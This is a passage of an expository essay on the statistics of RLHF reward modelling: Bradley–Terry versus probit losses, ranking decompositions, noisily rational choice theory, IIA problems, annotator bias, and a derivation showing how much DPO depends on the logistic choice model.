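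It is a limited advantage, because the logistic push levels off but never fades. The 10% error term that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 does make it fade. "On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences" takes another route, with losses ℓ for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same at every margin. If annotators flip a fixed share ε of labels at random, the average loss for a pair is

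(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

For a symmetric loss this equals (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) plus a constant, so as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the noise doesn't change which scores are best. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) rises from 1.4 at a margin of 0 to 6.0 at a margin of 6. A curved symmetric loss can't be convex, because if it bends upward on one side of zero it must bend downward on the other. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also proposes a replacement loss for flipped labels, with a correction that depends on the individual pair. The work on such losses suggests that a bounded push isn't enough.

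### From two options to many

With more than two options the closed form starts to matter. Luce's rule gives the probability that a person picks one response from n as a softmax, which takes n exponentials and a division. In the matching probit model, each response has a score s plus its own normal noise, and the person picks the highest total. If the noises are independent with variance 1,

P(i chosen) = ∫ φ(t) × [product over the other options j of Φ(t + s_i − s_j)] dt

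In Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed noise, the probability that one response beats several others at once is an integral with no closed form. For a response that would beat any one of three equally good rivals 73% of the time, numerical integration gives about a 51% chance of beating all three, compared with 48% from the Bradley–Terry softmax.

A one-dimensional integral like this is easy to compute. Adding up the integrand at 17 evenly spaced points is enough for the example, and takes almost no computation next to a pass through a language model. The integral becomes harder when the noises are correlated, as when an annotator who dislikes bullet points underrates two bulleted responses together. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, note that the logistic models don't capture correlations of this kind, while a joint normal distribution over the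 noise does. But the joint normal requires an integral over n − 1 dimensions. Train (1995), in *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning*, explains that this integral has no explicit solution, so researchers approximate it numerically or simulate it, for instance by drawing the noise many times and counting how often each option wins. Connors, Hess and Daly call the computation these probabilities require the key constraint on using the probit model. The softmax is easy to compute partly because it assumes Luce's choice axiom, which rules out the correlations that make the integral hard.

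The logistic form's computational advantage over the probit is larger for rankings than for pairs. The Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking of nine responses is a product of eight softmaxes, while the general probit probability is an eight-dimensional integral. Lambert reports that the developers of Starling, an early family of open chatbots, used a loss based on Plackett–Luce.

Many developers avoid the problem by splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and so give up the exact Plackett–Luce likelihood. If a person ranks A above B above C, and the strengths are a, b and c, then

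Plackett–Luce: a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c)

All pairs: a/(a + b) × a/(a + c) × b/(b + c)

The last factor is the same in both. Dividing through by powers of a turns what remains into

1 / [1 + (b + c)/a]  and  1 / [1 + (b + c)/a + bc/a²]

The extra term bc/a² makes the pairwise product smaller than the Plackett–Luce probability for any strengths. With strengths 3, 1 and 1, the ranking has a Plackett–Luce probability of 0.30 and a pairwise product of 0.28. The gradients of the log-likelihood also differ. For this ranking, Plackett–Luce gives a gradient of 0.4 for A's score and 0.3 for B's, while the sum over the three pairs gives 0.5 for A's and 0.25 for B's.

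When a ranking of A, B and C is split into pairs, the pairwise loss counts the comparison of A and C as new evidence, although it follows from the other two. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) calls this practice full rank-breaking and describes it as naive but widespread. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) proves that if people rank according to Plackett–Luce, the true scores minimize the pairwise loss on average over their rankings. However, the resulting estimates are less precise. According to *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (2020), pairwise methods can handle any kind of partial ranking but use the data less efficiently.

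For some partial rankings, splitting into pairs also takes much less computation. Suppose each person reports only which of 20 items comes tenth. The time needed to compute the exact Plackett–Luce likelihood grows with the number of possible orders of the nine items above it, which is 362,880, while the time needed for the pairs grows with 10 × 10 = 100.

Splitting rankings into pairs works equally well with a probit loss, because each pair needs only Φ and no integral. A developer who plans to split rankings gains nothing from the softmax's closed form.

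### Win counts and maximum entropy

Statisticians value the Bradley–Terry model for a property that the probit model really does lack. If w_i is the number of comparisons that item i has won, r_i is its score and m_ij is the number of times i and j have met, the log-likelihood of all the results is

Σ w_i r_i − Σ m_ij log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

where the second sum runs over pairs. Who beat whom matters only through the win totals. A summary that contains everything the data can reveal about the parameters is called a sufficient statistic, and here the win counts are one, given the schedule of comparisons.

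Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a tournament in which five teams play each other once. Teams A and B win three games each, C wins two, and D and E win one each. E beats A, one of the two strongest teams, and D beats E. Bradley–Terry rates D and E equally because they have the same number of wins against the same schedule. A probit model would put E above D because the normal curve gives more weight to an upset.

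Conversely, if win counts are sufficient and each result depends only on the two items' strengths, the model must be Bradley–Terry. The proof reverses three results that form a cycle (K beat L, L beat M, M beat K). Each item's win total stays the same, so the likelihood must too. That is possible only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero, which makes the log odds for each pair a difference between two scores.

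The fitted model also gives every item as many expected wins as it actually won. The maximum-entropy derivation starts from this requirement. Many sets of probabilities meet it, and the derivation picks the set with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to assume as little as possible beyond the win totals. For one comparison with probability p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and its slope is −log[p/(1 − p)]. At the maximum, this slope equals a difference between two constants, one for each item, so the log odds are a difference of scores and the curve is logistic. Luce doubted that maximum entropy was relevant to human choice, and the result depends on the decision to hold win totals fixed. The derivation is still a good reason to prefer the logistic curve for rating sports teams or exam scripts, since people affected by the ratings can see what the ratings are based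 on.

Very little of this carries over to reward models. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so their win counts are either 0 or 1 and don't condense the data. Matching those counts would require a predicted probability of 100% for every winner.

Part of the argument still holds if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Totals of the features then replace the win counts. If one feature is the length of the response, for example, the fitted model predicts exactly the total length of the responses that people chose. The probit model matches only a weighted version of such totals. A neural network learns its features along with its weights, so no fixed set of totals is sufficient for it. If training reached a minimum of the loss, the totals would still match for the features the network's final layer ended up using. But most developers, Lambert writes, train reward models for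 a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, so training generally stops before the totals match.

### Why Gaussian processes favor the normal curve

In other settings the normal curve is the easier one. A Gaussian process, the method that Chu and Ghahramani used in 2005, gives every item a normal distribution over possible scores instead of a single score. To predict a choice, one has to average the choice probability over that distribution. If the score difference has mean μ and variance s², the average under the probit model is

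Φ(μ / √(1 + s²))

because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal. With μ = 1 and s² = 1 the predicted probability is 0.76, compared with 0.84 if the difference were known to be exactly 1. The logistic curve has no such formula, and its average needs numerical integration or an approximation.

The normal curve also helps with learning. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that the probit likelihood is conjugate to the skew Gaussian process, an asymmetric relative of the ordinary Gaussian process. This means that updating a distribution in this family on comparisons gives another distribution in the family, so the result has an exact formula. The formula contains a normal integral with one dimension for every comparison, so it takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

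Approximations are therefore common. *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018), summarizing earlier work, describes one that replaces the updated distribution with a normal distribution centered on its peak. *DT-PBO* (2025) lists this method alongside another approximation and random sampling from the exact distribution. The normal approximation needs a likelihood with a single peak. The logistic likelihood also has one, so the probit loses part of its advantage when researchers use approximations.

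*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) includes probit models among its main examples and notes that researchers can use the same likelihoods with other machine-learning models. Neural reward models could use them, but a standard reward model outputs one number for each response, with no distribution to average over.

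## Does the theory of noisily rational choice justify the loss?

Developers have reason to use the logistic curve because it is convenient, but its convenience doesn't show that people choose according to it. The theory of noisily rational choice gives a reason to think they do. It assumes that each option has a value to the person choosing, and that people usually pick the more valuable option but make more mistakes when two values are close.

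The theory needs a single number for each response. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet four conditions. One is transitivity, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes this theorem as the result RLHF relies on to justify a scalar reward. Adding noise to the utilities allows for choices that go against them. The best argument for the logistic curve in particular is that three different starting points lead to it.

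### Three routes to the formula

Luce's route, from 1959, starts with a rule about menus. Suppose a person offered A, B and C picks them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. If C is no longer available, Luce's choice axiom requires the person to pick A with probability 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. For any menu S taken from a larger menu T,

P(i chosen from S) = P(i chosen from T) / [sum over the options k in S of P(k chosen from T)]

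If each option's strength is its probability in the larger menu, the probability of choosing A over B is p_A/(p_A + p_B), the Bradley–Terry formula. The axiom is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the odds of choosing A over B, 3 to 1 here, don't depend on the other options. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that Luce showed every model satisfying the axiom has this form.

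Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions, where narrowing the options in two steps should give the same result as choosing at once. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce thought that the result of a complex choice would probably depend on how people group the options. Comparing two long answers to a medical question is a complex choice, so his defense may not apply to it.

Economists start from random utility. A person perceives each option's value with some error, U = r + ε, and picks the option with the higher U. Suppose the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). With p = e^r as before, the probability that A's perceived value is at most x is

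P(U_A ≤ x) = exp(−p_A e^(−x))

The probability that both perceived values are at most x is the product of two such terms, exp(−(p_A + p_B) e^(−x)), which gives the distribution of the larger value. For the person to choose A at a perceived value of x, A's value must land at x and B's must fall below it. The density of that event is

p_A e^(−x) exp(−(p_A + p_B) e^(−x))

The density of the larger value is the same expression with p_A + p_B in place of the first p_A. The larger value therefore belongs to A with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B), whatever that value is. The same steps give Luce's rule when there are more than two options.

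The economist Daniel McFadden developed this approach in the 1970s and won a share of the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for it. Koyejo mentions an early application, forecasting demand for the Bay Area's BART trains before they were built. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies the reward-modeling loss as the economists' binary logit model and traces a line from McFadden's work to direct preference optimization.

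Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument for why the errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose a sensation results from a large number of small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the errors are approximately normal, and choices follow Thurstone's model. If it registers only the largest, the errors follow a Gumbel distribution or one of two related distributions, and all three lead to the Bradley–Terry model. Nobody knows whether an annotator reacts to the average impression that an essay makes or to the strongest one, so this argument is only a possible explanation for the logistic curve.

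Researchers in robotics and AI usually start from Boltzmann rationality, which borrows a formula from physics. The person picks option c with probability proportional to e^(κ r(c)), where κ is the rationality constant. (Most papers write it as β, which here stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) With two options,

P(A chosen) = e^(κ r_A) / (e^(κ r_A) + e^(κ r_B)) = σ(κ(r_A − r_B))

At κ = 0 the person picks at random, and when κ is large the person picks the better option almost every time. Setting κ = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

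Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the exponential with maximum entropy. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for a good enough option, and model a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. The Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy of all the probability distributions with that shortfall, and its κ falls as ε rises.

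For a single pair, however, the average shortfall already determines the choice probabilities, so there is nothing left to maximize. If A is one point better than B and the average shortfall is 0.27, the person must be picking B 27% of the time. The logistic curve appears only when the same κ applies to pairs with different gaps. If the shortfall were the same for every pair instead, the error rate would be 27% at a gap of 1 and 6.7% at a gap of 4, where the logistic curve gives 1.8%. To get a common κ, the modeler has to fix the average shortfall over the whole collection of pairs. That is a sensible way to describe annotators when all one knows is how good their choices are overall, but it is not evidence about how their errors are spread across pairs.

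### One model for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues' main contribution is to treat many kinds of behavior as the same kind of choice. For each kind of behavior, they specify the set of options the person was choosing from and a "grounding function" that maps each option to something the robot could do. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of what the person did.

For a comparison, the options are the two clips or texts, and each one maps to itself. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths that the person could have shown. For a correction, in which the person pushes a moving robot arm, the options are all possible pushes, and each push maps to a smoothly deformed version of the robot's path. Even switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it where it is and letting it carry on. Jeon and colleagues also include unintentional evidence. If nobody has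 walked on a carpet between the robot and its goal, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

We can then multiply the probabilities to learn one reward from all the evidence, with a separate κ for each type of feedback. In simulations on grids of colored squares, demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later.

The theory of noisily rational choice includes the Bradley–Terry loss as a special case. Comparisons are the safest data to apply the theory to, because the modeler knows exactly which options the person saw. With a demonstration, the modeler has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind. The theory could also be tested, because a reward learned from someone's comparisons should predict that person's demonstrations. But the grid simulations treated every choice as error-free, which corresponds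 to an infinite κ, so they don't test the shape of the logistic curve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers have used the general model widely and found it useful, but that it also has critics.

### What "Boltzmann-rational" can mean

If 73% of the choices on a pair go to A, the noise in the theory can stand for three different things.

| Source of the randomness | If the same person judges the pair again | What the 27% for B represents |
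|---|---|---|
| Noise within one person | The answer may change | Mistakes |
| Disagreement between people | The answer stays the same | People who prefer B |
| The modeler's ignorance | No prediction | Uncertainty left after fixing the average quality of choices |

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from disagreement between annotators. In their account, each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total, with no randomness. They point out a complication in assuming that the difference between two biases is logistic. An annotator's bias for response 1 over response 3 must equal the bias for 1 over 2 plus the bias for 2 over 3, but the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. Giving each response its own independent Gumbel bias solves the problem, because the differences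 are then logistic and also add up. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the randomness lies in the act of comparison.

The difference matters once a developer trains a policy on the scores. If the votes for B are mistakes, a policy that always gives answer A gives everyone the answer they prefer. If the votes come from people who prefer B, more than a quarter of users get the answer they like less, which raises the separate problem of pooling the preferences of people with different values.

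Ordinary preference data cannot settle which reading is right. Annotators can differ through carelessness or through taste, and agreement rates such as InstructGPT's 73% mix the two. Showing the same person the same pair twice would help to separate them, provided the person had forgotten the first answer. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal the mixture of preferences in a population, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

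### The rationality constant and the scale of the reward

The choice probability depends on κ and the reward only through their product. If A is one point better and κ = 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. If A is half a point better and κ = 2, the probability is also 73%, so we can't tell the two cases apart from that person's choices, however many we observe. Sun and colleagues note that the spread of the noise can be absorbed into the scores for the same reason. Koyejo's slides describe the usual remedy, which is to fix the noise variance by convention. The Bradley–Terry loss sets κ to 1.

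A one-point gap in reward means that annotators pick the better response 73% of the time, so the unit depends on who the annotators are. If a developer replaces contractors with experts who have the same preferences but are twice as consistent, every score gap doubles, and the same KL penalty has half as much weight relative to the reward.

When consistency varies within a dataset, the gaps themselves are distorted. Take two annotators who agree about the true values, one with κ = 2 and one with κ = 0.5, who each label half the data:

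| True gap | κ = 2 | κ = 0.5 | Pooled | Gap the loss infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 90.8% | 2.28 |

The percentages are the shares of choices that go to the better response. The inferred gaps are in the right order, but a gap that is really three times as large as another comes out only about twice as large, because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. If the annotators have judged some of the same pairs, a developer can estimate their relative consistency and correct for it.

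Variation between prompts is harder to correct because nobody compares responses to different prompts. A prompt where the answers differ little and annotators are careful can produce the same data as one where the answers differ a lot and annotators often make mistakes. Suppose annotators judge jokes more reliably than tax advice. The reward gaps will be larger for jokes than for tax advice, even if better tax advice is worth far more. Since the KL penalty has the same strength on every prompt, training will then move the policy further on jokes.

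A modeler could let κ vary from pair to pair, but without restrictions on κ, the theory would predict only that people choose the better response more than half the time.

### Buses, pets and near-duplicates

The best-known objection concerns IIA. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Most people would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even. The two buses are also equally likely to be chosen, so each option gets a third, and the predicted chance of driving falls from a half to a third.

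This problem is common in robotics, because there are usually many slightly different ways to follow the same route. Suppose one path goes to the left of a table and nine nearly identical paths go to the right. A person who doesn't care which side the robot takes chooses the left path half the time. Luce's rule can explain this only if the left path has a strength of 9 and each of the others has a strength of 1, so the robot infers that people like the left side 2.2 points more. An older fix assumes that people first choose an attribute, such as the side, and then an option that has it. *LESS is More* (2020) extends this to features that vary continuously, giving a path less weight the more similar paths there are.

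*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the text version. A model guesses a person's favorite pet, choosing from "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, adding "feline" should not reduce the share who choose "dog", but under the logit model it does. Language is prone to this problem because almost every message has close equivalents.

Xu and colleagues also show that this can reverse which answers a reward model favors. They use the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. If a large majority prefers GPT-4's answers, the fitted scores favor GPT-4 when each query contains one answer from each model, but they favor GPT-3.5 when each query contains one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4.

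Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones. When people choose between one of each, the detailed answer wins 60% of the time and scores 0.41 higher. When they choose among three detailed answers and one short one, the 60% split evenly, so each detailed answer wins 20% of the time and the short one wins 40%. Under Luce's rule the short answer must then be twice as strong as each detailed one, so it scores 0.69 higher. In this simplified example, the ranking reverses whenever the majority is smaller than 75%.

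In its 2019 experiments, OpenAI asked people for the best of four texts and used the same kind of loss. InstructGPT's labelers also saw several responses at once, but the team split their rankings into pairs. In the example, people ranking the answers would still put any given detailed answer above the short one 60% of the time, so the pairwise loss correctly gives the detailed answers higher rewards. Splitting rankings is therefore a useful safeguard if people group similar answers together.

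Pairwise comparisons are a good defense against the objection. Under IIA, the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. If annotators only ever see two responses at a time, each pair appears with no other options, so their choices can't violate the axiom. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual procedure of fitting a reward model to pairs and then training a policy on it.

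The defense works for IIA but not for the Gumbel derivation's assumption of independent errors, which also restricts how pairs relate to one another. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose people are evenly split between a poem about the sea and a poem about a dog, and someone corrects a spelling mistake in the sea poem. Perhaps 95% of people prefer the corrected version to the original. Bradley–Terry then requires 95% to prefer it to the dog poem too, although the correction would hardly sway someone who would rather read about dogs. If a developer fits the Bradley–Terry loss to equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, the fitted model predicts that 79% prefer the corrected version to the original, instead of 95%, and that 66% prefer it to the dog poem, instead of about half.

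This happens because a reader feels almost the same about the two sea poems, so those feelings cancel in the comparison. In effect, κ is large for similar responses and small for different ones. Responses sampled from one model are often similar, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to contrived examples. It is hard to say how large the problem is in practice, because most datasets have one vote per pair and checking the product rule requires many votes on the same pair.

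In voting theory, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" also means that a group's ranking of two options shouldn't depend on how people feel about a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses synthetic preferences to test whether RLHF meets this requirement. With only options R and B in the data, the trained policy almost always gives B, the majority's choice. Adding comparisons with a third option, G, makes it give R almost every time. Annotators could produce such data by comparing two options at a time, so the defense that they see only pairs doesn't apply. Because one set of scores has to fit all the comparisons, votes on G move the scores of R and B.

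### Mistakes that the noise doesn't describe

When the rewards of two responses differ by 6, the plain model predicts that people will choose the worse one only about once in 400 times. That leaves little room for careless answers, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random. Such mistakes, like clicking the wrong button or not reading the task, don't come from misjudging the responses, so it is wrong to model them as noise in the perceived values.

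Ignoring slips compresses the reward. If 10% of answers are random, a pair with a true gap of 3 gets 90.7% of the votes for the better response, and the plain loss gives an estimated gap of 2.3. A true gap of 6 gives an estimate of 2.9, and no estimate can exceed log(0.95/0.05), also about 2.9. A terrible response and a bad one can then look almost equally far below a good one. Even though the order is right, this is a serious distortion for a company that wants its model to avoid terrible responses above all.

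Biases shared by many people cause a different problem, because they push judgments the same way every time and so don't average out as the data grow, as random errors do. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on these judgments would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

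The data may not reveal a bias in annotators' choices. Suppose annotators unconsciously give longer responses a one-point bonus. A longer response that is really half a point worse will win 62% of the time, and a reward model trained with the loss will score it half a point better. The choices still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the bonus included in the reward, so no test of the curve could detect the bias. A probit model would learn it too, because the objection is to treating choices as evidence of what people value, whatever the curve.

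*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who chose exactly as the Boltzmann formula requires would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly. The formula therefore leaves out errors that come from not knowing enough. An annotator who can't tell whether a legal argument is sound makes this kind of error, and choosing more carefully wouldn't help. This weakens Jeon and colleagues' claim that Boltzmann rationality and satisficing are equivalent, because Simon's idea of satisficing was about people with limited knowledge and time.

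*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) calls for models that are personal, contextual and dynamic. Lambert raises similar objections to the utility theorem in his lecture. Preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on how a question is framed, and can form cycles when the options are complex. Noise can account for occasional inconsistencies of this kind, but not for a steady drift or a framing effect that everyone shares.

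### How wrong is the reward if the model of the person is wrong?

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so a model should be judged by how much its errors distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where an algorithm infers the reward by watching someone act.

Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions are continuous, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, in every situation and for every possible reward. The error, measured in squared distance, can exceed half the largest possible error. The proof changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely to happen by accident.

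Their second result rules such cases out by assuming that the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward parameters, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the error in the reward.

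They checked this in small grid worlds, where simulated people were shortsighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed player from near-perfect towards an imitation of the real players, the error in the inferred reward kept falling, and they saw no sign that a small mistake in the model of the player led to a disastrous reward.

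*Human irrationality* (2021) is less reassuring. The study simulated people with various irrationalities and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the irrationality and once assuming Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a shortsighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. The two studies are compatible, since Hong and colleagues' bound guarantees little when the model is far from the person's actual behavior, as it is for someone who can see only four steps ahead.

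*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the right reward from their behavior. The paper proposes an alternative model that allows for people who consistently deviate from the best course, and in its experiments this model predicted human behavior better than Boltzmann rationality did.

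This evidence concerns demonstrations and carries over only partly to comparisons. An annotator comparing two finished texts doesn't have to plan ahead, so shortsightedness about future moves can't distort the choice. But Hong and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply directly. A single comparison gives no information about features that the two responses share, so the loss has zero curvature in those directions and the bound is infinite. A large and varied set of comparisons can supply the missing curvature when the score is a weighted sum of features, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the guarantee still wouldn't apply directly.

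Horter and colleagues tested a correction on pairs. They keep the logistic formula but give every label its own rationality constant:

κ = σ(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the choice, and k and θ are settings tuned on held-out data. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets κ = 0.95 and one with an 80% probability gets κ = 0.05. When the two scores are equal, the choice with the higher κ pushes them apart about 20 times as hard as the other.

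One study used two sets of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, one of 205 questions and one of 30,000, and paired a sound answer with a biased one. By default, the biased answer won three times out of four. If κ, the assumed rationality of a choice, is fixed at 1, a reward model that minimizes the loss scores the biased answer log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. If κ is more than three times as large for the sound choices as for the biased ones, the sound answer scores higher instead. Language models trained with this adjustment to κ chose the sound answer more often than models trained without it and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

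The correction departs from the theory it starts from, because the value of κ depends on which answer the person chose, so the probabilities of the two possible choices no longer add up to 1. If the sound answer is one point better, and κ is 0.95 when the person chooses it and 0.05 when they choose the other, the probabilities add up to 1.21. The rationality constant here is a weight for how far to trust each label. The labels were also simulated, and every question had a sound answer by design. A language model has no such standard for deciding which of two people is biased when they disagree about a poem.

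## Does direct preference optimization need the Bradley–Terry model?

Convenience and the theory of noisy choice are reasons to fit a separate reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model, but it seems to give a stronger reason to use Bradley–Terry, because its derivation uses the formula. If the derivation failed without that formula, everyone who uses DPO would have to accept the logistic curve.

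In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out to avoid reinforcement learning, which they describe as complex and often unstable for large language models. It requires developers to train several models and keep generating text from the policy while it learns. Their method, DPO, replaces this with one classification loss on a fixed set of comparisons. On models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

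### The derivation

Take one prompt and give each possible response y a reward r(y). Policy training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The solution has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Each response's reference probability grows by a factor that depends on its reward, and the normalizing term Z makes the results add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

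r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Putting this expression into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so no policy does better than π*.

Here is an example with three responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | π_ref × e^r | Optimal probability | Log of optimal/reference |
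|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, which leaves 0.39. Keeping the reference policy gives an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. The optimal policy gives an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

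Each entry in the last column is a reward minus log Z, which is 1.027, so adding log Z to each entry gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The differences between entries already match the differences between rewards, since B is 1 above A and C is 1 above B.

For a language model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model works with), there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

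r(A) − r(B) = β Δ, where Δ = log[π*(A)/π_ref(A)] − log[π*(B)/π_ref(B)]

Call Δ the log-ratio gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is then σ(βΔ). Rafailov and colleagues put the policy they are training in place of π* and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. With Δ now measured from the chosen response to the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

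This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the score. If people's choices among the three responses in the example follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time, the policy with the lowest loss gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form after adding a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

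Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the β in the loss equals the strength of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the annotators' noise.

### What each step requires

Until the last step, the derivation assumes nothing about how people choose, so the rewards could be points in a game. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), the formula for the reward difference follows from the regularized objective and isn't limited to Bradley–Terry. Some papers still link the closed form for the optimal policy to the choice model. *TLRS-DPO*, for instance, derives that policy by "combining" the training objective with the Bradley–Terry assumption.

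Changing the penalty shows where the logarithm comes from. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, mention that a developer could replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance, such as χ². If the penalty is

(β/2) Σ [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² / π_ref(y)

the optimal probabilities in the example become 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46. Dividing them by the reference probabilities gives 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3, so the plain ratios are now the ones that differ by 1. (This works as long as no probability reaches zero.) The exponential in the closed form and the logarithm in DPO both come from the KL penalty, and would be there whatever curve described people's choices.

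For Z to cancel, the probability of a choice must depend on the rewards only through their difference. This is a weaker assumption about people than Bradley–Terry. The probit model satisfies it and gives the loss −log Φ(βΔ). Kruzhilov writes the general loss as −log F(βΔ), where F is the curve that turns the reward difference into a choice probability. In the example, if people follow the probit model with unit noise, fitting the probit loss to their choices gives the same optimal policy as before. The 10% error term that Christiano and colleagues used also fits, because 0.9σ(βΔ) + 0.05 depends only on the difference.

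The derivation fails if the choice probability depends on anything other than the difference between the rewards. If people picked C over B with probability r_C/(r_B + r_C), the true rewards of 1 for B and 2 for C would give 2/3. Without Z we only have −0.027 and 0.973, and the formula gives 1.03, which isn't a probability.

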